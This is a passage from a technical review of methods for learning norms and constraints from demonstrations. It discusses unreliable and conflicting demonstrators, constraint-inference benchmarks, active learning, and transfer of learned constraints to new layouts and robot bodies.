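Experimenters often make demonstrators unreliable by adding random actions, but this imitates only accidental violations. In the walled carpet room, a compliant demonstrator passes two cells next to the carpet, one before it and one after it. If 10% of its moves are random, with all four directions equally likely, it slips onto the carpet from each cell about 2.5% of the time, so about 5% of runs contain a slip, whether the detour takes two extra steps or twenty. Half of the slips happen after the demonstrator has gone around the carpet, when stepping on it gains nothing.

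A deliberate violator steps on from the near side to save time. A slip from the near side can produce the same four-step path, so a single run may not distinguish the two. Random actions also do not depend on the alarm, so they cannot imitate an exception. The agents that ignore the norm in Li and colleagues' café are closer to deliberate violators.

### How belief grows with each detour

Suppose a learner gives the norm "never carpet" a prior probability of 0.1, and the detour is two steps longer than the straight route. Without the norm, 12% of demonstrators would take the detour. If people always obey the norm, each detour multiplies the odds by 8.4. The odds start at 1 to 9, so the learner's belief rises to 0.48 after one detour, 0.89 after two and 0.985 after three. A single crossing of the carpet reduces it to zero, and no number of later detours can raise it.

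Now suppose that demonstrators ignore the norm on 10% of runs and choose their route on those runs as a norm-blind agent would. A detour multiplies the odds by 0.9 × 8.39 + 0.1 = 7.65, and a crossing multiplies them by 0.1. Five detours and one crossing give

(1/9) × 7.65⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 291

which is a belief of 0.997. Allowing for violations slows the learner down very little when there are none: after three detours, its belief is 0.980 instead of 0.985.

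More demonstrations can make up for less reliable ones, but the number needed rises steeply as reliability falls. The next table gives the typical growth in the odds per run (the geometric mean) for a learner that knows how often people ignore the norm.

| Runs that ignore the norm | Runs that cross the carpet | Growth in the odds per run | Runs for a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 8.4 | 4 |
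| 10% | 9% | 5.2 | 5 |
| 20% | 18% | 3.7 | 6 |
| 50% | 44% | 1.8 | 13 |
| 80% | 70% | 1.1 | 63 |

More data does not help a learner that badly underestimates how often people ignore the norm. If it assumes that they do so on only 1% of runs, it will eventually reject the norm whenever more than about 32% of runs cross the carpet. In the fourth row, it would therefore become more certain of the wrong answer with every batch of demonstrations. A testbed should include conditions in which the learner has to estimate this rate itself.

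A learner that expects occasional violations may also miss an exception to the norm. If the alarm was ringing during the one crossing, the learner may treat that crossing as a violation. If it also considers "never carpet unless the alarm is ringing", each crossing during an alarm favours that norm over the plain one by a factor of 10, because 88% of runs during an alarm are expected to cross under the exception and 8.8% under the plain norm. A designer who plants an exception should therefore include several runs in which it applies.

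### Six demonstrations, different verdicts

Other learners draw opposite conclusions from the same five detours and one crossing. A logical learner that requires its formula to fit every run must reject G ¬carpet ("never be on the carpet") because of the crossing. It might instead return "eventually goal", which all six runs satisfy.

The violation cost used by Kasenberg and Scheutz is less sensitive to the crossing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the crossing has a cost of 0.81 and the detours have a cost of zero, so the average is 0.135. An agent moving in random directions in this room has an expected cost of about 0.88. The difference is −0.74, compared with −0.88 if everyone had complied, so "never carpet" still ranks far above "eventually goal", whose difference is zero.

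That average weights each run equally. The action-based version of the method scores a policy that chooses at random among the actions seen in each state. If the policy gives every observed action the same chance, one crossing makes it cross half the time, at a cost of 0.405, whether there were five detours or five hundred.

Constraint learners differ in the same way. The method of Scobee and Sastry never adds a constraint that rules out a demonstration, so one crossing prevents it from forbidding the carpet. The neural network of Anwar and colleagues gives the carpet a value ζ between 0 and 1 instead. Leaving aside its penalty for excess constraints, training settles when the learner's policy crosses as often as the demonstrators do:

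ζe⁻⁴ / (ζe⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 1/6, so ζ ≈ 0.027

The carpet is then almost forbidden, but this value affects behaviour in the same way as a penalty of 3.6 points. It predicts that 92% of runs will cross the carpet in a room where the detour takes six extra steps. If the original crossing came from people who ignore the norm on a fixed share of runs, only about 19% would cross. Demonstrations from rooms with detours of different lengths would show which prediction is right.

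### Violations in the ICRL benchmark

Liu and colleagues used the robot tasks in their 2022 benchmark to test the effect of unreliable experts. They had the expert take random actions during recording, and built datasets in which 20%, 50% and 80% of the trajectories contained violations. As this share rose, the learned agents broke the hidden limit more often and collected less feasible reward. The adversarial method and the classifier were the most vulnerable. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, but its performance dropped sharply at 80%.

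Each percentage is the share of trajectories with at least one violating step. A half-cheetah run lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a trajectory with one violating step counts as much as a trajectory with hundreds. Two datasets at 50% could therefore contain very different amounts of misleading evidence. Reporting the share of violating steps as well would fix this.

The maximum-entropy method was robust, but it also had less performance to lose than the adversarial method. When it learned the half-cheetah task from clean demonstrations, it broke the limit in 40% of runs, while the adversarial method never did.

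The violations came from random actions, so the test covers only experts who break norms by accident. The benchmark already includes a norm-blind PPO agent that violates norms deliberately. Replacing 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert runs with runs from this agent would test deliberate violation with little extra work.

A learner designed for incomplete data does not necessarily handle errors in the data best. The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues groups ICRL methods by how much of the environment they assume the demonstrations cover. Of the 18 entries in its summary table, 12 assume full coverage, including the maximum-entropy methods, and six allow partial coverage, including the variational method. A maximum-entropy method was nevertheless the most robust to violations.

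Liu and colleagues tested the benchmark's learners under Gaussian movement noise with a mean of zero and spreads of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The learners generally coped until the spread reached about 0.1, possibly because of the size of the task. If the noise is added to the robot's position at every step and accumulates, a spread of 0.1 produces a typical drift of 3.2 units over 1,000 steps, slightly more than the distance from the start to the limit, while a spread of 0.01 produces only 0.3.

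Movement noise and clumsiness can both put the robot in a forbidden place, but with movement noise, the expert chose the right action and the environment produced the wrong result. A learner that sees actions as well as positions could tell the two apart.

### Learning curves

A comparison at a single dataset size can favour whichever learner suits that size, so a testbed should plot performance against the number of demonstrations. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) does this for robots that must infer a partner's physical limits from earlier joint work. It measures error as the normalised Hamming distance between the inferred and true constraints, which is roughly the share of entries that are wrong. In a task with two mobile robot arms, the error fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight.

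The same experiments show that the content of a demonstration can matter as much as the number of demonstrations. In a task with two fixed arms, watching both robots instead of only the constrained one roughly halved the learner's error at every number of demonstrations. In a simpler task with a rod, watching both helped substantially only with one or two demonstrations. The two robots are physically connected, so each one's movements reveal something about the other's limits. Bystanders who step aside or wait might provide similar evidence about a social norm, but these experiments do not test that.

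Few demonstrations can also make a learner too cautious, because a smaller dataset leaves out more harmless states. Many ICRL methods judge a whole trajectory by multiplying the ζ values of its steps. Papadopoulos and Vouros point out that one step unlike anything in the demonstrations can make the whole trajectory look unsafe. Even if each of 1,000 steps has a value of 0.999, the product is only 0.37. They also describe the opposite failure, in which a high reward leads the agent through states that the learner considers about as likely to be safe as unsafe. Their method, SafeQIL, therefore assesses steps individually.

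Number and reliability can interact, so a designer should vary them together. Norm researchers could copy the design of *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?* (2025), in which a human operator recorded 200 demonstrations of a robot picking up and placing an object under a constraint on its movement. The experimenters then trained 16 policies on datasets that varied in size and in how far the demonstrations strayed from the constraint. They produced larger violations by adding noise that was correlated over time, so an error at one moment tended to continue into the next. This noise resembles a drifting hand better than independent random actions do, but it still does not produce purposeful violations.

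### Letting the learner choose its demonstrations

A learner can need fewer demonstrations if it chooses where they begin and end. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, developed a method called GP-ACL that does this for obstacles of unknown shape. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a degree of uncertainty at every point in space. Each iteration has four steps:

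1. The learner finds the points where demonstrated paths press against the obstacle. At these points, a preference for short, smooth paths cannot explain the route.
2. It fits the Gaussian process to these points and draws several plausible boundaries from it.
3. On each boundary, it finds the point where the model is least certain.
4. It picks a start and a goal on opposite sides of that point, so that the demonstrator will probably have to bend around it, and requests a demonstration.

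Qiu and colleagues ran three iterations by default and compared the method with a random-sampling baseline. They scored each learner by the share of randomly chosen points that it correctly classified as permitted or forbidden.

| Simulated system and obstacle | GP-ACL | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first shape | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second shape | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third shape | 99.56% | 94.92% |
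| Quadcopter, hourglass | 99.19% | 94.23% |
| Point mass in 3D, three joined ellipsoids | 99.14% | 97.24% |
| Point mass in 2D, rectangle | 97.62% | 96.92% |

On the quadcopter task, active choice reduced the error from 5.8% to 0.8%. The improvement was much smaller for the rectangle. The scores look high partly because most points are easy to classify. If an obstacle covered 5% of the space, a learner that forbade nothing would score 95%. In the unicycle tests, both methods classified most of the obstacle's interior correctly and differed mainly near its edges.

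These results concern the number of demonstrations, not their reliability. A solver produced the simulated demonstrations, which always obeyed the constraint and were locally optimal (no small change would improve them). With less reliable demonstrators, active choice could make learning worse. In the carpet room, an active learner would request routes where avoiding the carpet takes a long detour, because compliance is most informative there. But a demonstrator with a carpet penalty of 3 usually takes a two-step detour and rarely takes a six-step one, so it would be most likely to cross the carpet on the routes the learner requests.

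*DISEIL* (2026) chooses demonstrations that target weaknesses in the current policy, though for learning a task instead of a norm. It returns a failed episode to an earlier state and has an expert continue from there. On an object-pushing task, it outperformed the strongest competing methods from about five demonstrations up to the limit of 20. Adapting it to norms would be difficult because a learner can tell when it has failed to reach a goal but not, without sanctions, when it has broken a hidden norm.

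### Learning without unsafe data

Some learners need examples of bad behaviour to work out where the limits are, and collecting these may be dangerous. CF-KKT, the method of Zhang and colleagues described earlier, avoids this by simulating likely violations. In four simulated mazes, it learned from about 30,000 steps of compliant behaviour. ICSDICE received the same steps plus another 7,000 that could include violations, taken from a less skilled agent. A planner then used each learned constraint to reach a goal from 20 starting points. The table gives the share of time steps that the planner spent in the true forbidden region.

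| Maze | True constraint | CF-KKT | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 4.2% | 17.4% |
| Wide | 3.2% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Disk | 0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

The first column is not always zero because the controller that follows the planned route can cut corners. On the zigzag maze, CF-KKT came within about three percentage points of a planner that knew the constraint.

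In the robot tasks, CF-KKT inferred the constraint from compliant runs alone, but Zhang and colleagues then trained the final agent partly on the less skilled runs, which included unsafe data, after removing the steps that the learned constraint marked as unsafe. They did this to match the procedure for the competing methods. The results therefore support learning a constraint without examples of violations, but they do not show that the whole agent can be trained without them.

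CF-KKT also depends on good experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that paths with a higher reward than the expert's break the constraint, but the proof assumes that the expert took the best permitted path, which they do not expect to hold exactly in practice. If a demonstrator needlessly walks around a bare patch of floor, the direct route across it would have a higher reward, so the method could mark the patch as forbidden. Their simpler method for constraints of known form showed signs of a related problem. They link its error in estimating the ant's limit to demonstrations that satisfied the optimality conditions less closely.

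A learner can infer norms that don't exist when demonstrators act suboptimally, and can miss real norms when demonstrators violate them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) addresses the first problem for reward learners. It combines demonstrations from several imperfect demonstrators and works with the set of rewards that could explain them, without assuming that any demonstrator is optimal. A testbed could check for nonexistent norms by having some demonstrators take pointless detours around bare floor and counting how often each learner forbids crossing that floor.

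## Testing learners on conflicting norms

A demonstrator may also break a norm because every available route breaks one. Suppose the carpet room has two routes of equal length to the goal. One crosses the carpet, and a person is standing in the other. A second norm forbids bumping into people, so a demonstrator heading for the goal has to break one of the two norms.

Suppose demonstrators must either cross a carpet or push past a person, and half the recorded runs do each. At least two explanations fit. Every demonstrator may hold both norms and weigh them equally, or half may hold only the carpet norm and the rest only the norm about people. When the person is gone, demonstrators who hold both norms avoid the carpet, but those without the carpet norm still cross it about half the time, so under the second explanation about a quarter of all runs cross it. A testbed for conflicting norms therefore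 needs some rooms without a conflict.

### Learning weights from one demonstrator

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, studied a single demonstrator who holds several norms. The designer gives the learner these norms as LTL formulas, and the learner infers only how much each one matters. It assumes that the demonstrator minimises

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_N V_N

where Vᵢ is the violation cost of norm i and wᵢ is its weight. The weights cannot be negative and add up to 1. The learner starts with trial weights and predicts what a demonstrator with those weights would do, making actions with a lower expected cost exponentially more likely. It then adjusts the weights to bring this prediction closer to the recorded actions, measuring the gap by KL divergence.

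The test uses a 3×3 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, with a "bad" cell directly above it and a "good" cell above that. One norm requires it to be in the good cell at all times, and the other forbids the bad cell. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in one of the other three directions otherwise.

The norms still conflict after the agent reaches the good cell. An agent that stays there by pushing against a wall slips into the bad cell on one step in 15. Because its attempts to leave the bad cell sometimes fail, it spends about one step there for every 14 in the good cell. This matches the ratio of weights at which the demonstrator gives up on the good cell.

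For each of four sets of weights, the learner received ten episodes of ten steps. It also had to consider two distractor norms, "never be in the good cell" and "always be in the bad cell". The table gives the weight of the good-cell norm first, then the weight of the bad-cell norm.

| Demonstrator's behaviour | Ratio of bad-cell to good-cell weight | True weights | Recovered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
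| Goes straight through the bad cell | Below 1.82 | 0.50; 0.50 | 0.668; 0.332 |
| Goes through the centre | 1.82 to 9.5 | 0.25; 0.75 | 0.324; 0.673 |
| Goes along the right-hand side | 9.5 to 14 | 0.08; 0.92 | 0.082; 0.898 |
| Ignores the good cell | Above 14 | 0.06; 0.94 | 0; 0.934 |

In the top three rows, the recovered weights produced exactly the demonstrator's policy. They differ from the true weights because every ratio within a row leads to the same behaviour. A testbed that scored the error in the weights would penalise the learner for failing to recover information that the demonstrations do not contain.

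In the bottom row, the learner gave a weight of 0.066 to "never be in the good cell", and its policy was wrong in some states. At every step, an agent breaks either this norm or its opposite, so only the difference between their weights affects behaviour. The learner had therefore inferred a slight aversion to the good cell, but the demonstrator had avoided that cell only because of the risk. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that the error came from the setting for how strictly the model prefers actions with lower penalties. The layout may have contributed, because an agent that keeps away from the bad cell also keeps away from the good cell next to it.

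They did not run a reward learner in this domain. A reward with one number for each of the two marked cells could express the same trade-off, so the grid does not test the extra expressive power of temporal logic. The method is also slow, because at each step the planner evaluates every combination of norms it could suspend, which means 16 combinations for four norms and more than a million for 20.

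### When disagreement counts as permission

The same research group later turned to a faster method without weights. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little (2025) describe the earlier methods as feasible only in small domains. Their new learner treats an action as obligatory if it is the only one demonstrators take in a given state. If demonstrators take different actions there, it permits all of them and forbids everything else.

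Scheutz and Little tested the learner in a simulated supermarket with 12 programs that detect norm violations, such as shoplifting, blocking the exit or standing too close to another shopper. For the task of fetching a basket, they recorded 1,000 runs by a trained agent. The learner inferred an obligation in 278 of the 349 states where the agent had a decision to make. It then completed the task almost every time from the start of training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 episodes to do well. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that many of the 278 obligations may just be the trained agent's habits.

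The method assumes that all demonstrators follow the same norms and never break them. If half the shoppers obeyed a norm that the other half did not hold, the learner would treat both kinds of behaviour as permitted. It would also be misled when a demonstrator had to break one norm to keep another. If everyone crosses the carpet to avoid bumping into a person, the learner concludes that crossing is obligatory in that state and keeps no record that crossing also broke a norm.

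The supermarket's existing norms are enough to test conflict. A designer could place a crowd so that a shopper must either stand too close to someone or block the exit. The violation detectors would record which norm each demonstrator broke.

### Several demonstrators and a judge

In *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peschl, 2021), an agent learned from ten demonstrations to rescue workers from a burning warehouse while pursuing a goal of its own. Peschl assumed that the demonstrated norms were consistent with one another and left conflicting norms to later work. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) took up that work in *MORAL*, which presents a method called Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning.

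MORAL has two stages. It first learns a separate reward function from each demonstrator's runs, so it must know who made each run. It then learns how to combine these functions by showing pairs of runs to a judge, who says which is better. For candidate weights w, it assumes that the judge prefers run i to run j with probability

exp(w · rᵢ) / [exp(w · rᵢ) + exp(w · rⱼ)]

where rᵢ lists the total reward of run i under each reward function. Each answer updates a probability distribution over the weights, and the agent trains on the average weights. MORAL selects pairs for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights.

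Peschl and colleagues tested it on two tasks, using a program to judge the agent's runs. In the emergency task, which has only one demonstrator, six lost people stand on a 6×6 grid and the agent has 75 steps. The agent earns 0.1 points for each step at a fire extinguisher, and 50 demonstrations show an agent rescuing people. The program picks the run that saves more people and breaks ties by time at the extinguisher. After 25 answers, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. A method that learns one reward function from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people and spent 12 steps at the extinguisher after 1,000 answers, but it had neither the demonstrations nor the known reward for the extinguisher.

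The delivery task has two demonstrators with conflicting priorities on a 16×16 grid. One helps people and the other cleans dirty tiles, and both avoid stepping on vases. The agent also earns a point for each package it delivers, but it has only 50 steps, which is too few to do everything. The judge has a target ratio of deliveries, people helped and tiles cleaned, and Peschl and colleagues tried every combination of 1, 2 and 3. Most of the trained agents came close to the target ratio. The ratio does not measure the total amount of work, so an agent that did one of each task would match an equal ratio as well as one that did five of each.

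They also tested whether a hostile judge could overturn a norm the demonstrators agreed on. They removed the delivery reward and had the judge always prefer the run that broke more vases, but the agent still learned to break fewer. Both learned reward functions discouraged breaking vases, and the method could not give either a negative weight. The delivery reward does not depend on vases, and agents broke more of them when deliveries had a high priority.

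The demonstrations in this task do not show which norm should take priority, because each demonstrator pursues one aim and never has to weigh it against the other demonstrator's. The judge alone settles the conflict, so the results depend on the quality of its answers. When a random 10% of those answers were meaningless, the agents' ratios moved much further from the requested ones.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the preferences of many agents instead of a single judge. It groups agents with similar preferences and learns a set of weights and a policy for each group, so it does not have to settle the agents' disagreements. Its tests use synthetic MDPs.

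### Different aims under a shared constraint

Demonstrators may also have different goals while obeying the same norm. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that this can keep a constraint learner from forbidding too much, because experts doing other tasks show that some actions one expert never took are allowed.

In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah and colleagues test this case without telling the learner who made each run. Two simulated experts cross a small grid to the same goal. One prefers grass, the other prefers rocks, and neither may enter water. The learner receives ten runs from each in random order and has to be told that there are two experts. Their method, MOCI, repeats three steps:

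1. It estimates the probability that each run came from each expert.
2. It updates each expert's preferences, giving more influence to the runs that probably came from that expert.
3. It forbids further cells one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry's method does, but judges the fit on both experts' runs together.

On a 5×5 grid, MOCI's constraints had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method like Scobee and Sastry's and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' neural network. If each cell counts as either forbidden or permitted, MOCI got less than one cell wrong on average, and the maximum-likelihood method got about six wrong.

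Separating the experts explains little of this improvement. When Shah and colleagues set MOCI to model a single expert, its error was only 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two experts in the same experiment. Modelling the second expert raised the log-likelihood by just 0.033 per run, so 20 runs are only about 1.9 times as likely under two experts as under one. MOCI's main advantage may be that it learns preferences, whereas the maximum-likelihood method takes the reward as given.

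The two experts prefer different terrain but follow the same norms. A stricter test would forbid rocks to one expert and grass to the other. MOCI could not return either prohibition as a constraint, because its candidate constraints include only cells that neither expert has visited. It might represent them as strong dislikes instead.

Another approach to shared constraints, which Liu and colleagues describe in their 2024 survey, would fail such a test in a different way. This method, by Lindner and others, treats any mixture of the demonstrators' average behaviour as safe, so it works without information about what each demonstrator wants. But if one demonstrator always keeps left and another always keeps right, an agent that keeps left half the time also counts as safe, although it breaks each norm half the time.

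The four testbeds give their learners different parts of the answer.

| Method | What the learner knows about the norms | Who made each run | Preference answers | What it has to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse norm conflict resolution | Their formulas, mixed with distractors | One demonstrator | None | Their weights |
| Scheutz and Little | Nothing in advance | Anyone; all assumed to share the same norms | None | Obligations and permissions |
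| MORAL | Nothing in advance, but it may know a task reward | Labelled | 25 in the main tests | A reward function per demonstrator, and weights |
| MOCI | That they forbid certain cells | Unlabelled, but the number of experts is known | None | Each expert's preferences and the shared constraint |

A designer could compare these methods on the same conflict by adding one kind of information at a time. The learners would start with unlabelled runs, then receive the demonstrators' identities, then the candidate norms, and finally a judge's answers. Each method would join the comparison once the information it needs is available.

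### A ranking or a trade-off?

The judge in the emergency task ranks people above time at the extinguisher, so no amount of that time makes up for a lost person. MORAL can only add up weighted rewards, but it can reproduce this ranking because the task is finite. An agent can earn at most 75 × 0.1 = 7.5 points at the extinguisher, so any weights that make a person worth more than that put people first.

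Without such a limit, weights can fail, because no single reward function can represent a strict ranking of two continuous quantities, as Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*. Their method, LORI, learns an ordered list of reward functions in which a lower one matters only when the higher ones nearly tie. They applied it to about 2.5 million preferences implied by US decisions on which patient received a donated liver. In an ordinary reward function, one day of a patient's need counted as much as 1.6 days of benefit, so about 104 days of benefit would offset a 65-day difference in need. In the rewards LORI learned, no benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days. Smaller differences could be outweighed, so the decisions looked like a trade-off in some cases and a strict ranking in others.

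The carpet room can test for this difference by setting one grave breach against a growing number of minor ones. The demonstrator chooses between two equally long routes. One requires bumping into a person once, and the other requires crossing n cells of carpet. A demonstrator who ranks the norms crosses the carpet however large n is, while one who weighs them switches to the other route once n is large enough.

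Suppose that each carpet cell has a cost of 1 point and that demonstrators choose a route with probability proportional to exp(−cost). The table shows how often they choose the carpet. The erratic demonstrator uses exp(−0.1 × cost) instead.

| Carpet cells (n) | Bump costs 10 | Bump costs 10, erratic | Bump costs 5 for half the group, 15 for the rest | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 71% | 99% | 100% |
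| 7 | 95% | 57% | 56% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 13 | 5% | 43% | 44% | 100% |
| 20 | Under 0.1% | 27% | 0.3% | 100% |

One erratic demonstrator looks almost the same as a divided group between 7 and 13 cells, but the two differ clearly at 1 and 20. Labels showing who made each run also distinguish them, because at 10 cells two runs by the same person agree 50% of the time for the erratic demonstrator and 99% of the time in the divided group.

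Crossing a short stretch of carpet gives almost no evidence about whether the norms are ranked. A crossing of 5 cells favours a ranking over a bump penalty of 10 by a factor of 1.007, while a crossing of 20 cells favours it by a factor of about 22,000. But a bump penalty of 40 would fit the longer crossing as well as a ranking does. Tests with more carpet than any demonstration contained therefore measure the learner's built-in assumptions rather than what it learned. When the hidden norms have weights, the designer should choose weights that make demonstrators switch routes within the range of carpet lengths shown.

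Discounting can make a demonstrator's weights produce the same choices as a ranking. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total penalty for even an endless series of carpet steps is at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the penalty for the first step. If a bump at the moment of that first step has a penalty more than 10 times as large as the step's, the demonstrator never switches. The designer should use short episodes without discounting, or a discount factor close enough to 1 for the switch to occur.

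Some demonstrators may neither rank the breaches nor weigh them. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, allow two outcomes to be incomparable. In their example, a robot pollinates a garden, and its supervisor has no preference between pollinating only tulips and pollinating two kinds of flower in an order that does not start with tulips. Their learner returns an automaton with a partial order over outcomes, but a person must tell it when two outcomes are incomparable, because choices alone may not show this. A demonstrator who considers a bump and a stretch of carpet incomparable might choose either route at any n, much like one who chooses at random.

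## Testing transfer to new layouts, bodies and contexts

A transfer test changes the environment after learning, so that copying the demonstrators' route and following their norm lead to different behaviour. In the carpet room, an agent that replayed one recorded six-step detour would get a perfect score without learning anything about carpets. If the designer moved the carpet onto the detour, the same six steps would break the norm.

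An agent can fail a transfer test because it missed the norm or because it cannot do the task in the new environment. To tell these apart, the designer should also run the agent there with the norm stated outright.

### New layouts

After the newcomer had learned in NormGym's café, Li and colleagues also tested it in other buildings, where the doors, obstacles and destinations are in different places. The table gives the percentage of joint successes (both goals met with no violations), first in the café and then in the unseen layouts.

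| Agent | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 → 69.4 | 48.5 → 54.5 | 66.7 → 54.2 | 30.3 → 24.2 | 55.3 → 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 → 44.4 | 45.5 → 57.6 | 20.8 → 29.2 | 48.5 → 36.4 | 44.0 → 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 → 36.1 | 0 → 0 | 37.5 → 14.6 | 15.2 → 15.2 | 24.0 → 16.7 |
| Image-based reinforcement learner | 44.4 → 8.3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 9.1 → 0 | 12.7 → 2.0 |
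| Sol, told the norm | 100 → 100 | 84.8 → 84.8 | 91.7 → 83.4 | 84.8 → 87.8 | 90.7 → 88.7 |

Sol did only slightly worse overall, but on access norms it fell from 25 successes in 36 episodes to 16. When told the norm, it succeeded in every access episode in both settings, so the problem was probably in the beliefs it had written down. A belief that describes a forbidden door by its position in the café is of little use in a library. Eight of the 11 procedure norms concern only timing, such as moving on even-numbered turns, and mean the same thing in any building. Opus and Sol did slightly better on procedure norms after the move, but with three episodes per norm, the difference could be due to chance.

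The reinforcement learner's successes fell from 19 in 150 episodes to three. It also reached fewer goals, 11.3% instead of 16%, so some of the decline may come from poorer navigation. It had trained only in the café, where "the left door" and "the door at this position" meant the same door, and nothing in its training favoured the first description. It would be fairer to train it in several layouts and test it in another.

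A learner can avoid this problem if its features describe relations between things instead of positions on a map. In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023), a robot learns to keep a certain distance from a wall and then does the same along a new wall.

### New bodies

A norm can also apply to agents that move differently. Anwar and colleagues tested this in 2021. Their method had learned a limit on backward movement from the ant robot, and they transferred that limit to an ant with two disabled legs and to a simple point robot, which is rewarded for circling the origin at a distance of 10 units.

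Both new agents reached the level of an expert. The classifier and the adversarial learner also produced agents that never broke the limit, but these agents earned less than a norm-blind agent whose runs ended at its first violation. The constraints these two methods learned evidently forbade far too much. The adversarial learner had matched the expert on the original ant, so its error appeared only in the transfer test.

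Before transferring the constraint to the point robot, Anwar and colleagues retrained it on the ant's x and y position alone, because the ant's other measurements are specific to its body. The transfer therefore depended partly on this choice of features.

### When a violation becomes unavoidable

Position alone may not be enough to describe safe behaviour. Suppose a norm forbids cars from entering a pedestrian zone, and two cars approach it at 10 metres per second. A car with speed v and deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. The first car brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 10 metres, while the second brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 25.

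A law-abiding driver of the second car is never 15 metres from the zone at full speed, because from there the car could not avoid breaking the norm, even though it would not have broken it yet. A learner that sees only law-abiding drivers therefore has no evidence that this state is permitted.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove a general version of this result. They distinguish the failure set, where the violation has already happened, from the backward reachable tube, which also includes every state from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding it. The proof has two steps:

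1. An expert who avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube, because no safe path passes through it. Forbidding either set leads to the same best behaviour, so compliant demonstrations cannot distinguish them.
2. An ideal classifier compares how often an unconstrained learner and the expert visit each state. It assigns infinite cost to the states that the learner visits and the expert never does. If the expert visits every state outside the tube, those states are exactly the tube.

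The condition in the second step is hard to meet, but Qadri and colleagues note that demonstrations of many tasks make it easier because together they cover more of the permitted states. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, note that the learned set of unsafe states becomes too large if the expert avoids safe states for other reasons.

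Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars that had to avoid a circular obstacle. Both cars drift forward at 0.6 units per second, and a disturbance can push them by up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car can change its speed by up to 1.5, enough to reverse faster than the disturbance can push it. The other car can change its speed by only 0.7, so it can barely reverse. The learner used about 200 tasks per car and recovered a different constraint for each, although the obstacle was the same. Each constraint resembled the tube that a separate solver computed for that car, and the less agile car's region was larger. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to states that the experts rarely visited.

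They add that most earlier experiments used agile agents, whose tube is almost the same as the failure set. This may be one reason the ant's limit transferred so well.

### Transfer between the two cars

If the first car uses the constraint learned from the second, it obeys the norm but has to start braking 25 metres from the pedestrian zone, when 10 would be enough.

In the other direction, the learned constraint forbids being closer than 10 metres at full speed. A planner that looks ahead still makes the second car brake at 25 metres, because braking any later would take it into the forbidden states. A program that only checks whether the current state is forbidden would brake too late. Yang and Sibai use inverse constraint learning to train a filter that corrects unsafe actions as they arise. For this purpose the tube is more useful than the failure set, as long as the filter is used only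 on the body it was trained for.

Qadri and colleagues expect overcaution even when a constraint passes from a moderately agile agent to a less agile one. This does not seem to follow if the more agile agent can make every move the other can, as in their experiments. If the less agile agent can stay safe forever on a path, the more agile agent could copy that path from any point on it, so no point on the path lies in the more agile agent's tube. The less agile agent can therefore take all its safe paths without breaking the learned constraint. Overcaution would arise if each agent had a different strength, for example if one braked well and the other steered well.

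Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the original norm by learning a constraint from each of several bodies and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. With the two cars, this would leave the first car's tube, which still extends 10 metres from the zone at full speed. Adding a car that steers well would shrink the forbidden set further. They also suggest using features that do not depend on how the agent moves. If the learner is given only positions, and some drivers drive slowly up to the edge of the pedestrian zone, the demonstrations will show that every position outside the zone is permitted.

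### What a learned reward must get right

Reward learners face a similar problem. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies a learner that knows the constraints and infers the reward, the reverse of the usual inverse constrained reinforcement learning problem. In its simplest example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, and it picks each in proportion to exp(reward). It would take the second action 88% of the time, but a constraint allows at most 75%, so it takes that action exactly 75% of the time.

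Any reward advantage of at least ln 3 ≈ 1.1 for the second action would produce the same behaviour. A learner that ignores the constraint infers an advantage of 1.1, so it predicts that the agent will still choose the second action 75% of the time if the designer lifts the constraint. The agent would actually choose it 88% of the time.

Even without constraints, some changes to a reward leave behaviour the same. Potential shaping replaces the reward r(s, a) with

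r(s, a) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)]

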